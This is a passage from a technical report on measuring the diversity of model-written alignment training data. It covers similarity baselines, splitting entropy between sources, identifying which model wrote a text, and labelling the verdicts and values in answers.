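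The labels provide stronger evidence against two clusters than the clustering algorithms do. Three algorithms found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic in the new answers. But on samples of 750 original answers, two of the three found no more than three clusters, and one sometimes found a single cluster. Only models checked the labels, however. When a separate model instance judged whether a river was present without seeing the first labels, it agreed with them on 100 of 100 new answers and 98 of 100 original ones.

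Time is also an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics, which Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting any data, it had the least varied answers within each model. When Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers per topic by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time and 72 percent of those about change, but only 23 percent of those about nature. A developer who tested a generator on one prompt could therefore badly misjudge how varied its output is.

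People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models' preference for that metaphor also doesn't prove that something is wrong with them. If 80 percent of people also chose a river, the models would have low diversity on this prompt but high fidelity to the population. Neither team measured what people would write.

### Eight models among the fifty most similar answers

Jiang and colleagues used another measure of overlap between models. For each query, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 answers most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about 8 models, which Jiang and colleagues interpreted as strong convergence.

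Schaeffer and colleagues calculated what to expect at the opposite extreme, where an answer's wording reveals nothing about which model wrote it. A random draw of 50 answers would then contain

25 × [1 − C(1200, 50)/C(1250, 50)] = 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models.

This is the rarefaction formula from the previous section, with models as the groups. A count of 8 is closer to 1 than to 21.9, so the same result could support the claim that models remain fairly distinct. A proper baseline would be the count for 25 sources known to be diverse, which nobody has yet measured. Neither 1 nor 21.9 is a proper baseline, because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw.

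Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper is more cautious than the wording that Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. They now say that the score for unrelated prompts is "not a matched baseline", describe the two clusters as regions of a chart, and present changes to training as one part of a broader remedy. It is unclear whether they made these changes because of the criticism. They kept the warning about training data from several models.

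### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that both earlier papers lack, although on different prompts and models. It uses OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The team chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human answers. They had 23 open-weight models from five families answer each prompt 50 times, for a total of 448,500 answers. Their measure is the *homogenization gap*:

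gap = mean similarity of model answers − mean similarity of human answers to the same prompts.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Mean similarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 | 0.200 |
| Different models | 0.750 | 0.093 |
| Different people | 0.657 | – |

Answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages. The average gap in similarity ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. This comparison is uneven because it sets repeated answers from one model against single answers from several people. Davey and colleagues defend it on the grounds that most people hear from many humans but consult the same model. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of whether models give similar answers, and that gap is less than half as large. Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 languages,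 but less alike in Basque.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much mixing generators can reduce similarity. In a large pool with equal shares from *k* models, a random pair comes from the same model with probability 1/*k*, so the expected similarity is 0.750 + 0.107/*k*. This gives 0.857 for one model, 0.804 for two and 0.777 for four. Going from one model to four would therefore close 40 percent of the gap to human answers. Adding more models would not bring the similarity below 0.750 unless the developer chose models that differ more than average.

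The gap for a single model held up well in further checks. It was positive in every language with two other embedding models, and also with a score that uses no embeddings and only counts shared four-character sequences. Length was a concern because model answers averaged 2,337 characters and human answers 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the score for character sequences, from 0.141 to 0.138. (Since this cut most model answers but only 38 percent of human ones, it often compared the opening of a model's answer with a complete human answer.)

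Davey and colleagues ran none of these checks on the comparison between different models, so the gap of 0.093 depends on one embedding model and is not controlled for length. The answers from five Qwen models also include their reasoning before the final answer, which has no equivalent in the human answers. The size of this gap is therefore less certain than the size of the single-model gap.

Greater diversity was sometimes a sign of failure. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than people were, and all eight included a very small model, either Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B. Outside English, these two models often produced incoherent text, which lowers similarity. A developer who chose generators only by their diversity scores might select the ones that work worst.

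Models that translated better into a language also tended to give less varied answers in it. An increase of one standard deviation in translation quality went with an increase of 0.036 to 0.039 in the gap, depending on the embedding model. This correlation doesn't show that better language skills reduce diversity. Differences between languages are also hard to interpret because the prompts were not translations of each other, so their topics varied.

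The human similarity of 0.657 is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found, using the same embedding model, for model answers with different ideas. A common model style may raise that baseline, but this comparison is only weak evidence because the prompts and languages differed.

### Why clean human answers are hard to collect

One way to get a human baseline is to pay people to answer the same prompts as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with crowdworkers on three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use the results as a baseline. They argue that a credible collection would need attention checks and a way to verify where each answer came from. Those precautions add cost and may change who takes part.

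If some "human" answers come from the same few chatbots, the human set probably looks more uniform than it should, which makes the models look less homogeneous by comparison. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote after ChatGPT became available, so this may also affect the multilingual study, but the study's gap between human and model answers is large enough that the models still look narrower.

Human answers are also scarce. Davey and colleagues know of no other multilingual, open-ended collection with at least three human answers per prompt, and most prompts in theirs have only about three. Three answers give only three pairs to compare, so the human average for a single prompt is very noisy. Averaging over 390 prompts reduces the noise, but three answers are too few to set a baseline for any one prompt.

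One alternative baseline is existing human writing that answers a shared question, such as application essays and exam answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a study by Moon and colleagues (2025) of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Such writing covers only the questions that institutions ask, few of which resemble the dilemmas in an alignment corpus.

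### Baselines for a training corpus

A developer should compare answers to the same prompt before averaging over the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 50 unrelated prompts with the same number of answers to each. Only about 2 percent of pairs of answers share a prompt. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.80 and all others have 0.11, the average for the whole corpus is 0.124. If the answers to each prompt became more varied and their similarity fell to 0.70, the average would fall only to 0.122. An average over the whole corpus could therefore hide a large change in how varied the answers to each prompt are.

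The baseline for different ideas is the easiest to build, because a developer can write the differences in deliberately. For the heirloom question, the developer can request answers that recommend confessing now, confessing later, staying silent or asking the sister what she wants, and then measure how similar they are. Charter and Coin documents written from the same plan already form such pairs. The similarity within each pair shows how alike two documents can be while endorsing different rules, so any similarity threshold for calling documents redundant would have to be higher.

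Comparing a corpus with human answers shows whether it is narrower than what people would write. For verdicts, this matters mainly on questions where the developer wants several stances. The developer would then want to know which stances are missing.

Comparing a corpus with an earlier one can show whether a change to the pipeline, such as a new judge, has reduced diversity, provided both use the same prompts, sample sizes and embedding model. It can't show whether the earlier corpus was diverse enough, and a developer who compares each corpus only with its immediate predecessor can miss a slow decline. If the effective number falls 5 percent with each version, no single drop looks serious, but after ten versions the total drop is about 40 percent. Such a decline is plausible when models train on each other's output. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites 2024 research in which repeated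 training on synthetic data steadily reduced the diversity of models' writing. Keeping the first corpus as a fixed reference, along with any available human answers, would make the decline visible.

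## Comparing sources and identifying which model wrote a text

A corpus from several generators can be diverse because each generator's output varies, because the generators differ from each other, or both. A developer needs to know which, since adding a generator changes the mix of judgments only if it differs from the others.

Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text. These classifiers are often right, but their accuracy doesn't show that a mixture of models is diverse in its values and judgments. A narrower version of the same test can help assess that diversity.

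### Splitting the diversity of a mixture

*Within-source diversity* is the diversity each source has alone, and *between-source diversity* is the part that arises because sources differ. Suppose every source supplies the same number of texts, and someone has sorted the texts into categories, such as the judgments they reach. Then

between-source entropy = entropy of the pool − average entropy of the sources.

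This quantity is also called the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. It is also the *mutual information* between source and category, which is how much learning a text's source reduces uncertainty about its category, on average. Before we know the source, the uncertainty is the entropy of the pool. Afterwards, it is the entropy of that source; averaged over sources, this is the second term in the formula. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much a text's category reveals about its source.

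If the sources supply unequal numbers of texts, the average is weighted by their shares. With *wₖ* as the share of source *k*, *pₖᵢ* as the share of category *i* within that source and *p̄ᵢ* as its share in the pool, the between-source entropy is also

Σₖ *wₖ* Σᵢ *pₖᵢ* ln(*pₖᵢ*/*p̄ᵢ*).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one source from the pool, so this version shows which source is the most unusual. *The decomposition of Shannon's entropy and a confidence interval for beta diversity* applies it to forest plots in French Guiana, with plots as the sources and tree species as the categories.

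Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

effective number of the pool = within-source number × between-source number.

The within-source number is the exponential of the average source entropy, and the between-source number is the exponential of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For equally weighted sources, the between-source number ranges from 1, when all sources have the same category shares, to the number of sources, when any two have no categories in common. Ecologists use the same product rule for the species in a region and its sites. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities and behave sensibly only after conversion to effective numbers. In *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, Jost (2007) uses the product rule to derive the form of the within-site part.

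Three generators might answer a question with three possible judgments: confess now, confess later or stay silent. If every generator has shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent in that order, so does the pool. The entropy of the pool and the average entropy of the generators are both 0.639, so the difference is 0. Mixing the generators leaves the effective number of judgments at 1.89.

If each generator instead favours a different judgment, choosing it 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, the average entropy is still 0.639. But each judgment's share of the pool is (80 + 10 + 10)/3 = 33.3 percent, so the pool's entropy is ln 3 = 1.099. The difference is 0.460, and exp(0.460) = 1.58. The pool's effective number of judgments is 1.89 × 1.58 = 3.

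The table adds two more extreme mixtures and shows what happens if the developer drops one generator.

| Judgments of the three generators | Within | Between | Pool | Pool after dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/10/10, same favourite | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 80/10/10, different favourites | 1.89 | 1.58 | 3.00 | 2.58 |
| Always one judgment, different for each | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
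| All three judgments equally often | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Three of these pools have an effective number of 3, but they depend on the mixture of generators to different degrees. If each generator only ever gives one judgment, dropping a generator removes a judgment from the corpus. A single generator would be enough to reach an effective number of 3 if every generator gives all three judgments equally often.

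The result also depends on how the texts are categorized. If two generators always give the same advice but each uses its own fixed phrase for it, the between-source number is 2 when texts are categorized by exact wording and 1 when they are categorized by advice.

The Vendi Score is also the exponential of an entropy, so the split works for embeddings. With cosine similarity and samples of equal size, the between-source number is the pool's score divided by the geometric mean of the sources' scores. This needs no labels, but it counts only differences that the embedding model represents.

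Small samples make sources look more different than they are. Suppose two generators each write one answer to a prompt, and both are equally likely to recommend confessing or waiting. Half the time their answers differ, and the between-source number is 2 instead of the true value of 1. In larger samples of *N* texts, the entropy difference is too high by about (sources − 1)(categories − 1)/(2*N*) on average. For three sources, three categories and 30 texts, that is 0.067, which raises the between-source number from 1 to about 1.07. If each source has written several answers to each prompt, a developer can estimate the excess by shuffling the source labels among the answers to each prompt and recalculating.

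### How attribution works

*Attribution* means predicting from a text alone which source produced it. The older methods come from *stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style, and were developed for human authors. They rely heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers tend to use these at fairly steady rates whatever their subject. They also use the order of parts of speech and short sequences of characters.

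To identify which model wrote a text, researchers usually give every model the same prompts, train a classifier on some of the answers and test it on the rest. Random guessing is right 1/*k* of the time if each of *k* models wrote the same number of texts. If the numbers differ, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the model that wrote the most. That baseline is 45 percent for the drafts in the Dispatch corpora, where GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the most.

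A simple classifier such as logistic regression gives each word or phrase a weight for each model and adds up the weights. The weights show which words matter. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further to name a text's source. It can also use word order and meaning, but it is harder to find out what it relies on.

Fine-tuned language models usually identify a text's source better than classifiers based on word counts, sometimes by a lot. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, compared both on news articles by people and eight older models, including GPT-3 and Vicuna. The word-count classifiers had an average F1 of 46.8 percent, and the fine-tuned classifiers averaged 71 percent.

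### Five chat models from 2024

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the best-known results in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They then fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers from each, and it identified the source of the remaining answers with 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Logistic regression on single words and word pairs still reached 85.5 percent.

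Models from one family were harder to separate. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

To find out what gives a model away, the team altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting marks removed | 95.1% |
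| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |

(The paper gives the original accuracy as 97.8 percent in its table of rewriting results and 97.1 percent everywhere else.)

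Word choice alone accounts for much of the signal, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only about six points. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models, and stylometry has long used this kind of difference to identify writers. Openings also help identify the model. A classifier given only the first token of each answer was right about half the time.

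The paraphrases and translations don't quite establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that meaning matters more than exact wording. A paraphrase or translation can keep the order of the points, the number of examples and the length of the answer, and a classifier can use all of these. A one-paragraph summary removes more of that structure, and accuracy falls to 58.1 percent. The remaining signal suggests that the models also chose different points to make, but the prompts were general, so this is not evidence that the models would resolve a moral dilemma differently.

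### Models inherit marks from synthetic text

Generators can pass their habits on to the models that train on their output. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier that separated the two families with 96.5 percent accuracy before could afterwards do so with only 59.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. (The match with the Qwen figure appears to be a coincidence.)

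They also ran the reverse experiment, training one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier told the resulting models apart with 98.9 percent accuracy. Because the copies started out identical, the difference came from the training text, which had made two different models alike in the first experiment.

An alignment corpus from one generator is likely to give the trained model that generator's style as well, so even a developer who only wants to teach conduct has a reason to care about style. Sun and colleagues didn't train a model on a mixture of generators' outputs, so their results don't show whether it would blend the styles, switch between them or mostly imitate one. They also studied only habits that a classifier can find in the output, not the transfer of hidden traits.

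### Results from 2026

Newer models are still recognisable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Logistic regression on formatting, grammar, words and embeddings together identified the correct model 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still 55.9 percent after another model had paraphrased every answer and a script had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

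Some pipelines end with one model rewriting every document. The paraphrasing results of Sun and colleagues and of Modarres and colleagues suggest that traces of the model that wrote the draft can survive this step. Rewriting a document to fit a constitution may change it more than paraphrasing does, so fewer traces might remain.

Accuracy depended strongly on the task. A classifier trained on other prompt sets was tested on 40 prompts of each kind. Its accuracy was 95.3 percent for arguments and advice, 87.8 percent for creative writing, 84.7 percent for explanations, 39.4 percent for combining source material and 35.9 percent for rewriting a given text. Modarres and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each task allows. Advice conversations are common in alignment corpora, so the models that wrote them are probably easy to recognise. It is unclear whether the models in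 this test gave different advice or the same advice in different forms.

Models with a common ancestor can also be told apart by their text. A smaller model distilled from Mistral NeMo 12B (trained to imitate it) was distinguishable from the original with 99.6 percent accuracy. For two similar pairs from the Llama and Gemma families, accuracy was between 74 and 78 percent.

Some models can now tell which model wrote a text without being trained to do so. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave five models one text at a time, with no examples or list of candidates, and asked which model had written it.

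| Model guessing | Right company, all texts | Right company, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.0% |

The three most accurate models mistakenly attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. This may be partly because a model guesses a familiar name when it doesn't recognise a text. But the three also found Claude's dry wit in these texts far more often than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies had trained models on Claude's output. A developer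 who mixes texts from Claude and Kimi K3 may therefore get less stylistic disparity than they would expect from two different companies' models.

The guessing models cited both punctuation and conduct as reasons for their guesses. They associated Claude with spaces around dashes and charitable treatment of opposing views, GPT with curly quotation marks and a habit of flagging missing evidence, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. A model can be identified by traits that bear on honesty, such as inventing quotations, or by traits that don't, such as dash spacing. The stated reasons may differ from what led to the guesses.

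Political text is closer to the content of an alignment corpus. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which several models assess political statements in assigned roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed 55 statements, such as a claim that stricter gun laws would reduce mass shootings. All four had the same instructions, and the prompts concealed the models' identities. Texts from two other models formed a fifth class, "unknown".

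A small language model, T5-base, learned to identify which model wrote an analysis, with an average F1 of 0.991 on statements it hadn't seen in training and 0.978 on a separate set of 24 new statements. The models were therefore distinguishable even with fixed instructions and a narrow task. One clue was GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". This could reflect a difference in judgment, if GPT-5.2 withholds a verdict more often than the other models, or only a difference in style, if the others reach the same verdict in other words. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

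### Recognisable models can still be alike

*Artificial Hivemind* finds that different models give similar answers, which can be true even when attribution accuracy is high. Attribution needs only one reliable difference, however small, and that difference may barely change a similarity score that averages over everything the embedding represents.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human texts from their first 500 words and compared each continuation with the original. They scored style on six dimensions, each combining many grammatical features. The models differed, and some imitated the original style closely. In English, however, most of them shifted the texts in the same directions, for instance towards a more informational and less personal style. A mixture of texts from such models could contain several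 recognisable styles and still vary less than human writing.

### What attribution implies about judgments

Identical texts do imply identical judgments. If two sources produce the same distribution of texts for every prompt, then anything a labeller reads from those texts also has the same distribution, including verdicts and values. In terms of mutual information, a label can't reveal more about the source than the full text does. (This assumes that the labeller sees only the text and not the name of its source.)

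A classifier can tell two generators apart even when mixing their output adds no diversity of judgment. Suppose both give the same advice in the same words, but only one puts spaces around its dashes. If every answer contains a dash, a classifier can identify the generator every time. Real models aren't this similar, but formatting alone was enough for 73.1 percent accuracy in the test with five chat models. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes research by Suzuki and colleagues in which randomness in training left identifiable marks even on models trained on identical data.

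Low accuracy is also weak evidence that texts from different sources are indistinguishable, because the classifier may be bad at the task. Dietrich asked Llama-3.3-70B to identify the source of political analyses without giving it examples. It was right about 20 to 24 percent of the time on a small sample, which is no better than guessing among four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.4 percent without examples and 99.6 percent with them.

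A more basic limitation is that attribution detects only differences between sources. If three generators each give all three judgments equally often, they can't be told apart by their judgments, even though their pooled judgments are as diverse as possible. Attribution can also be perfect when all three always recommend confession, if each has its own catchphrase, although the effective number of judgments is then 1.

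Attributing single texts to their sources can also miss differences in diversity. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five sampling temperatures had produced an answer, and it was right only 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Yet temperature changes the diversity of a whole dataset so reliably that Zhu and colleagues used it to test their scores. A typical answer may look much the same at a high or low temperature, with the difference becoming clear only across many answers.

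### Predicting the source from the judgment alone

A sharper test would hide the text and predict the source from the stance, judgment or value label alone, given the prompt. If this works, the sources differ in what they conclude or in the reasons they give, and formatting can't be responsible unless it influenced the labels. A developer could run the test in four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to every source and collect several answers from each.
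2. Have a labeller who doesn't know the sources record each answer's verdict and the values it treats as reasons.
3. Use half of the answers to estimate how often each source gives each label on each prompt, and then predict the source of the other half.
4. Repeat the prediction after shuffling the source names within each prompt, to see what accuracy chance alone would produce.

For the three generators whose most common judgments differ, the best strategy is to guess the one that produces the observed judgment most often. This is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. For the three generators with the same most common judgment, the judgment doesn't help identify the generator, and accuracy stays at 33 percent. A classifier given the full texts might reach 97 percent accuracy in both cases.

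Even a real difference in judgment between generators may allow only modest accuracy in identifying the source. If one generator recommends confession 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the best possible accuracy with equal numbers of answers is (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The between-source number is 1.02, so mixing these two generators barely increases diversity despite the 20-point gap. Each source's shares and the between-source number are therefore worth publishing along with the accuracy.

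Differences in style can affect the verdict labels. A labeller might record a verdict as "undecided" because the prose is full of hedges, even though the answer clearly recommends confession. Labelling a plain paraphrase of each answer, and having people check a sample, would reduce this risk. Labels can also be too coarse. If "confess now" and "confess later" count as one verdict, the test can't distinguish sources that differ only on timing.

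Splitting the answers to each prompt, as in step 3, tests whether sources differ on those prompts. To test whether a source has a general tendency, such as putting honesty ahead of loyalty, the developer needs labels that apply to many prompts and should use test prompts that are not in the training half.

In the closest existing experiment, *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), nine model judges scored 120 items three times each. A classifier given only the scores on each part of the rubric identified the judge with 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The judges agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore differed consistently in how they scored, not only in how they wrote.

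These are quality scores, however, and they may differ partly because some judges are harsher than others. If one judge gives two answers 8 and 6 and another gives them 5 and 3, the scores distinguish the judges, but both prefer the first answer and would label the pair identically in a preference dataset. For preference pairs, the label to test is therefore which answer the judge picked.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) also reports large differences between model judges, here in evaluating business risk assessments. The judges' average bias ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points, which the paper contrasts with the similarity of model-written text in *Artificial Hivemind*. If judges also differ in the answers they prefer, a developer might gain more diversity of judgment by mixing judges than by mixing generators. Neither study tests this on moral questions.

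### When sources answer different prompts

All of these comparisons can mislead if the sources answered different prompts. Suppose one generator wrote 90 answers about fraud and 10 about family disputes, and another wrote 10 about fraud and 90 about family disputes. Both refuse every request to help with fraud and recommend honesty in every family dispute. Refusals make up 90 percent of the first generator's judgments and 10 percent of the second's, so the between-source number is 1.44, and guessing the source from the judgment is right 90 percent of the time. Within prompts, the between-source number is 1 because the generators agree on every prompt.

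Pooling can also hide real disagreement. If one generator recommends telling the truth about the heirloom and keeping quiet about a friend's affair, and another recommends the reverse, both recommend telling the truth equally often overall. The between-source number is then 1 for the whole corpus but 2 on each prompt. The remedy for both problems is to calculate the entropy difference separately for each prompt, average the differences, and take the exponential of that average.

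A related problem is that text classifiers can learn topics instead of sources. In Dietrich's data, the average word similarity between analyses by the same model was 0.589 when they covered the same statement and 0.104 when they covered different ones. If analyses of one statement are in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can score well partly by memorizing them. With about 220 training texts, F1 was 0.941 when the sets shared statements and 0.866 when they didn't. With about 880 texts, the gap shrank to 0.005. Modarres and colleagues also kept all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.

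They also corrected for the content that the prompt contributes. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This raised accuracy using embeddings from 66.0 to 83.8 percent. The correction requires every model to have answered the same prompt, so it is useful for studying a set of generators but not for attributing an isolated text.

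Many finished corpora don't allow this kind of comparison. In the Dispatch pipeline, for example, no two generators wrote from the same plan. Even if all four received a similar range of plans, the judge may have rejected one generator's unusual drafts more often than another's, so the difference in the surviving documents would partly come from the judge. To compare the generators, a developer could give the same few hundred plans to all four and label the drafts before filtering. Labelling them again after filtering would show how much of the difference the judge had added or removed.

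## Measuring diversity of values and judgments directly

To compare what sources conclude, and not only how they write, a developer needs labels for the conclusions. A person or a model can assign the labels by reading the texts, or the developer can set tasks in which the source's choice is the label. Either way, the developer has to decide what to record and check that the labels are right.

### Verdicts and reasons need separate labels

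*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of preference pairs built from a survey of people's values. In one example, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the worker is afraid of being fired. One answer recommends reporting the dangers through official channels instead of joining, while the other supports joining if the workers are organised. Safety and the worker's job count as reasons in both answers, so a list of the values in each would be identical even though the answers give opposite advice.

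Texts can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two texts advise keeping quiet about a friend's affair, one because the friend spoke in confidence and the other because the friend's partner is seriously ill. They agree on what to do but put different people first. If the partner recovers, only the first text's reason still applies, so a model trained on one text might then behave differently from a model trained on the other.

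A stance differs from both because it can concern a general question, such as whether it is ever right to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. A text can take the stance that honesty usually comes first and still recommend silence in an unusual case. Judgments are easiest to compare among responses to the same prompt, while stances on general questions can be compared across prompts.

Four new answers to the heirloom question show how much the choice of label matters:

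| Answer | Judgment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her, because she deserves the truth." | tell | honesty |
| "Tell her before the movers clear their names." | tell | self-protection |
| "Don't tell her. It would only hurt." | don't tell | her feelings |
| "Tell her gently. Finding out later would hurt more." | tell | her feelings |

The effective number of judgments is 1.75, of values 2.83, and of combinations of the two 4. If a text gives several values as reasons, the labeller can list them all and mark the one that prevails. The strike answers would then get different labels, "job over safety" and "safety over job".

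Judgment labels rank the two original corpora as expected, with B more diverse than A. All four answers in Corpus A tell the user to own up, so a single judgment has a share of 100 percent and the effective number is exp(0) = 1. The four answers in Corpus B recommend four different actions, so each has a share of 25 percent and the effective number is 4. Distinct-1 gave the opposite ranking, with 1.00 for A and 0.45 for B. If the labels also distinguished timing, the "today" in one of A's answers would raise A's effective number to 1.75, still far below B's.

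Since only one of the eight answers states a value, a labeller should record "none stated" for the other seven instead of guessing that everyone who recommends confession cares about honesty.

### Extracting single opinions

A long document can contain a dozen judgments, and a single label would lose most of them. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) therefore splits texts into single opinions before measuring their diversity. It tests which prompting methods produce more varied opinions, using seven chat models from different companies and 100 WildChat questions that allow several reasonable positions, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women.

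DeepSeek v3.2 lists every claim in each answer that someone could agree or disagree with. Its prompt excludes plain facts, self-descriptions, empty hedges and practical instructions. Excluding practical instructions could cause problems in a corpus of advice, because the prompt keeps claims of the form "We should do X" but drops steps such as "Start small", and "Tell her the truth today" could be classified as either. A developer who reused this prompt for an alignment corpus would need to specify that recommendations count as claims.

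Yao checked the extraction in several ways:

- Three extractions from the same answers gave nearly the same opinions, with an average overlap of 0.948 out of 1.
- Yao read 398 extracted opinions and judged 98.2 percent of them to be correct. Claude Sonnet judged 98.4 percent of a larger sample of 1,851 to be correct.
- A second extractor, Kimi K2.5, ranked the prompting conditions almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.986), although its opinions for individual answers overlapped with DeepSeek's by only 0.57 on average.

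The 98.2 percent figure measures *precision*, the share of extracted opinions that are genuine. It doesn't measure how many opinions the extractor missed. The low overlap between the two extractors suggests that the method is better for comparing large sets of answers than for listing the opinions in any one of them.

### Diversity within and between conditions

After extracting the opinions, Yao embeds them and measures their diversity within each prompting condition, using mean pairwise distance, the number of clusters and the Vendi Score. The last two measures grow with the number of opinions, so Yao uses rarefaction to compare conditions with the same number of opinions.

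Two further measures compare conditions with each other. One is the share of clusters in one condition that have no close match in the other. The second is

β-Vendi = Vendi Score of the pool − weighted average of the two conditions' Vendi Scores,

where the weights are each condition's share of the opinions. If two conditions of equal size each score 20 and their pool scores 30, β-Vendi is 10. (The between-source number in the previous section divides where this formula subtracts, and would give 1.5.)

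Both measures are above zero even when the conditions are the same, because two samples from one source never match exactly. To find this *noise floor*, Yao split the opinions from a single condition into random halves and compared them. The β-Vendi was 4.0, and 29 percent of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. A developer who didn't know the noise floor could mistake 29 percent unmatched clusters for a real difference between two generators.

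However, the floor has to suit the comparison. Yao compared five personas' answers in separate three-turn conversations with the same personas' answers in a group discussion, and found that 79 percent of clusters had no match. Subtracting the 29 percent floor leaves about 50 points, and Yao concludes that the two formats produce largely different opinions. But that floor comes from DeepSeek's answers without any persona, which are less varied. When Yao divided 20 personas into random groups of five, all answering in the same format, between 59 and 82 percent of one group's clusters had no match in another's, depending on the model. These figures aren't a proper floor either, because the groups contained different personas and fewer opinions, but they suggest that the true floor for the two formats is well above 29 percent.

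### One sentence about an occupation

The main experiment varied the amount of detail in the persona given to the model. The shortest version was one sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", sometimes with an instruction to answer from that perspective. Longer versions added demographic details and then a biography of about 150 words. The table gives the mean pairwise distance between opinions when each persona answered once.

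| Model | No persona | Occupation | With basic demographics | Full biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

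For most models, the occupation alone accounts for most of the gain from a full biography, but for Llama, the exception, it accounts for about half. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location clearly lowered the score for GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004, and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015, while an occupation added 0.028 to 0.085.

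The distances still come from an embedding model, so they are less certain to measure disagreement. Two opinions can be far apart just because they concern different aspects of a question.

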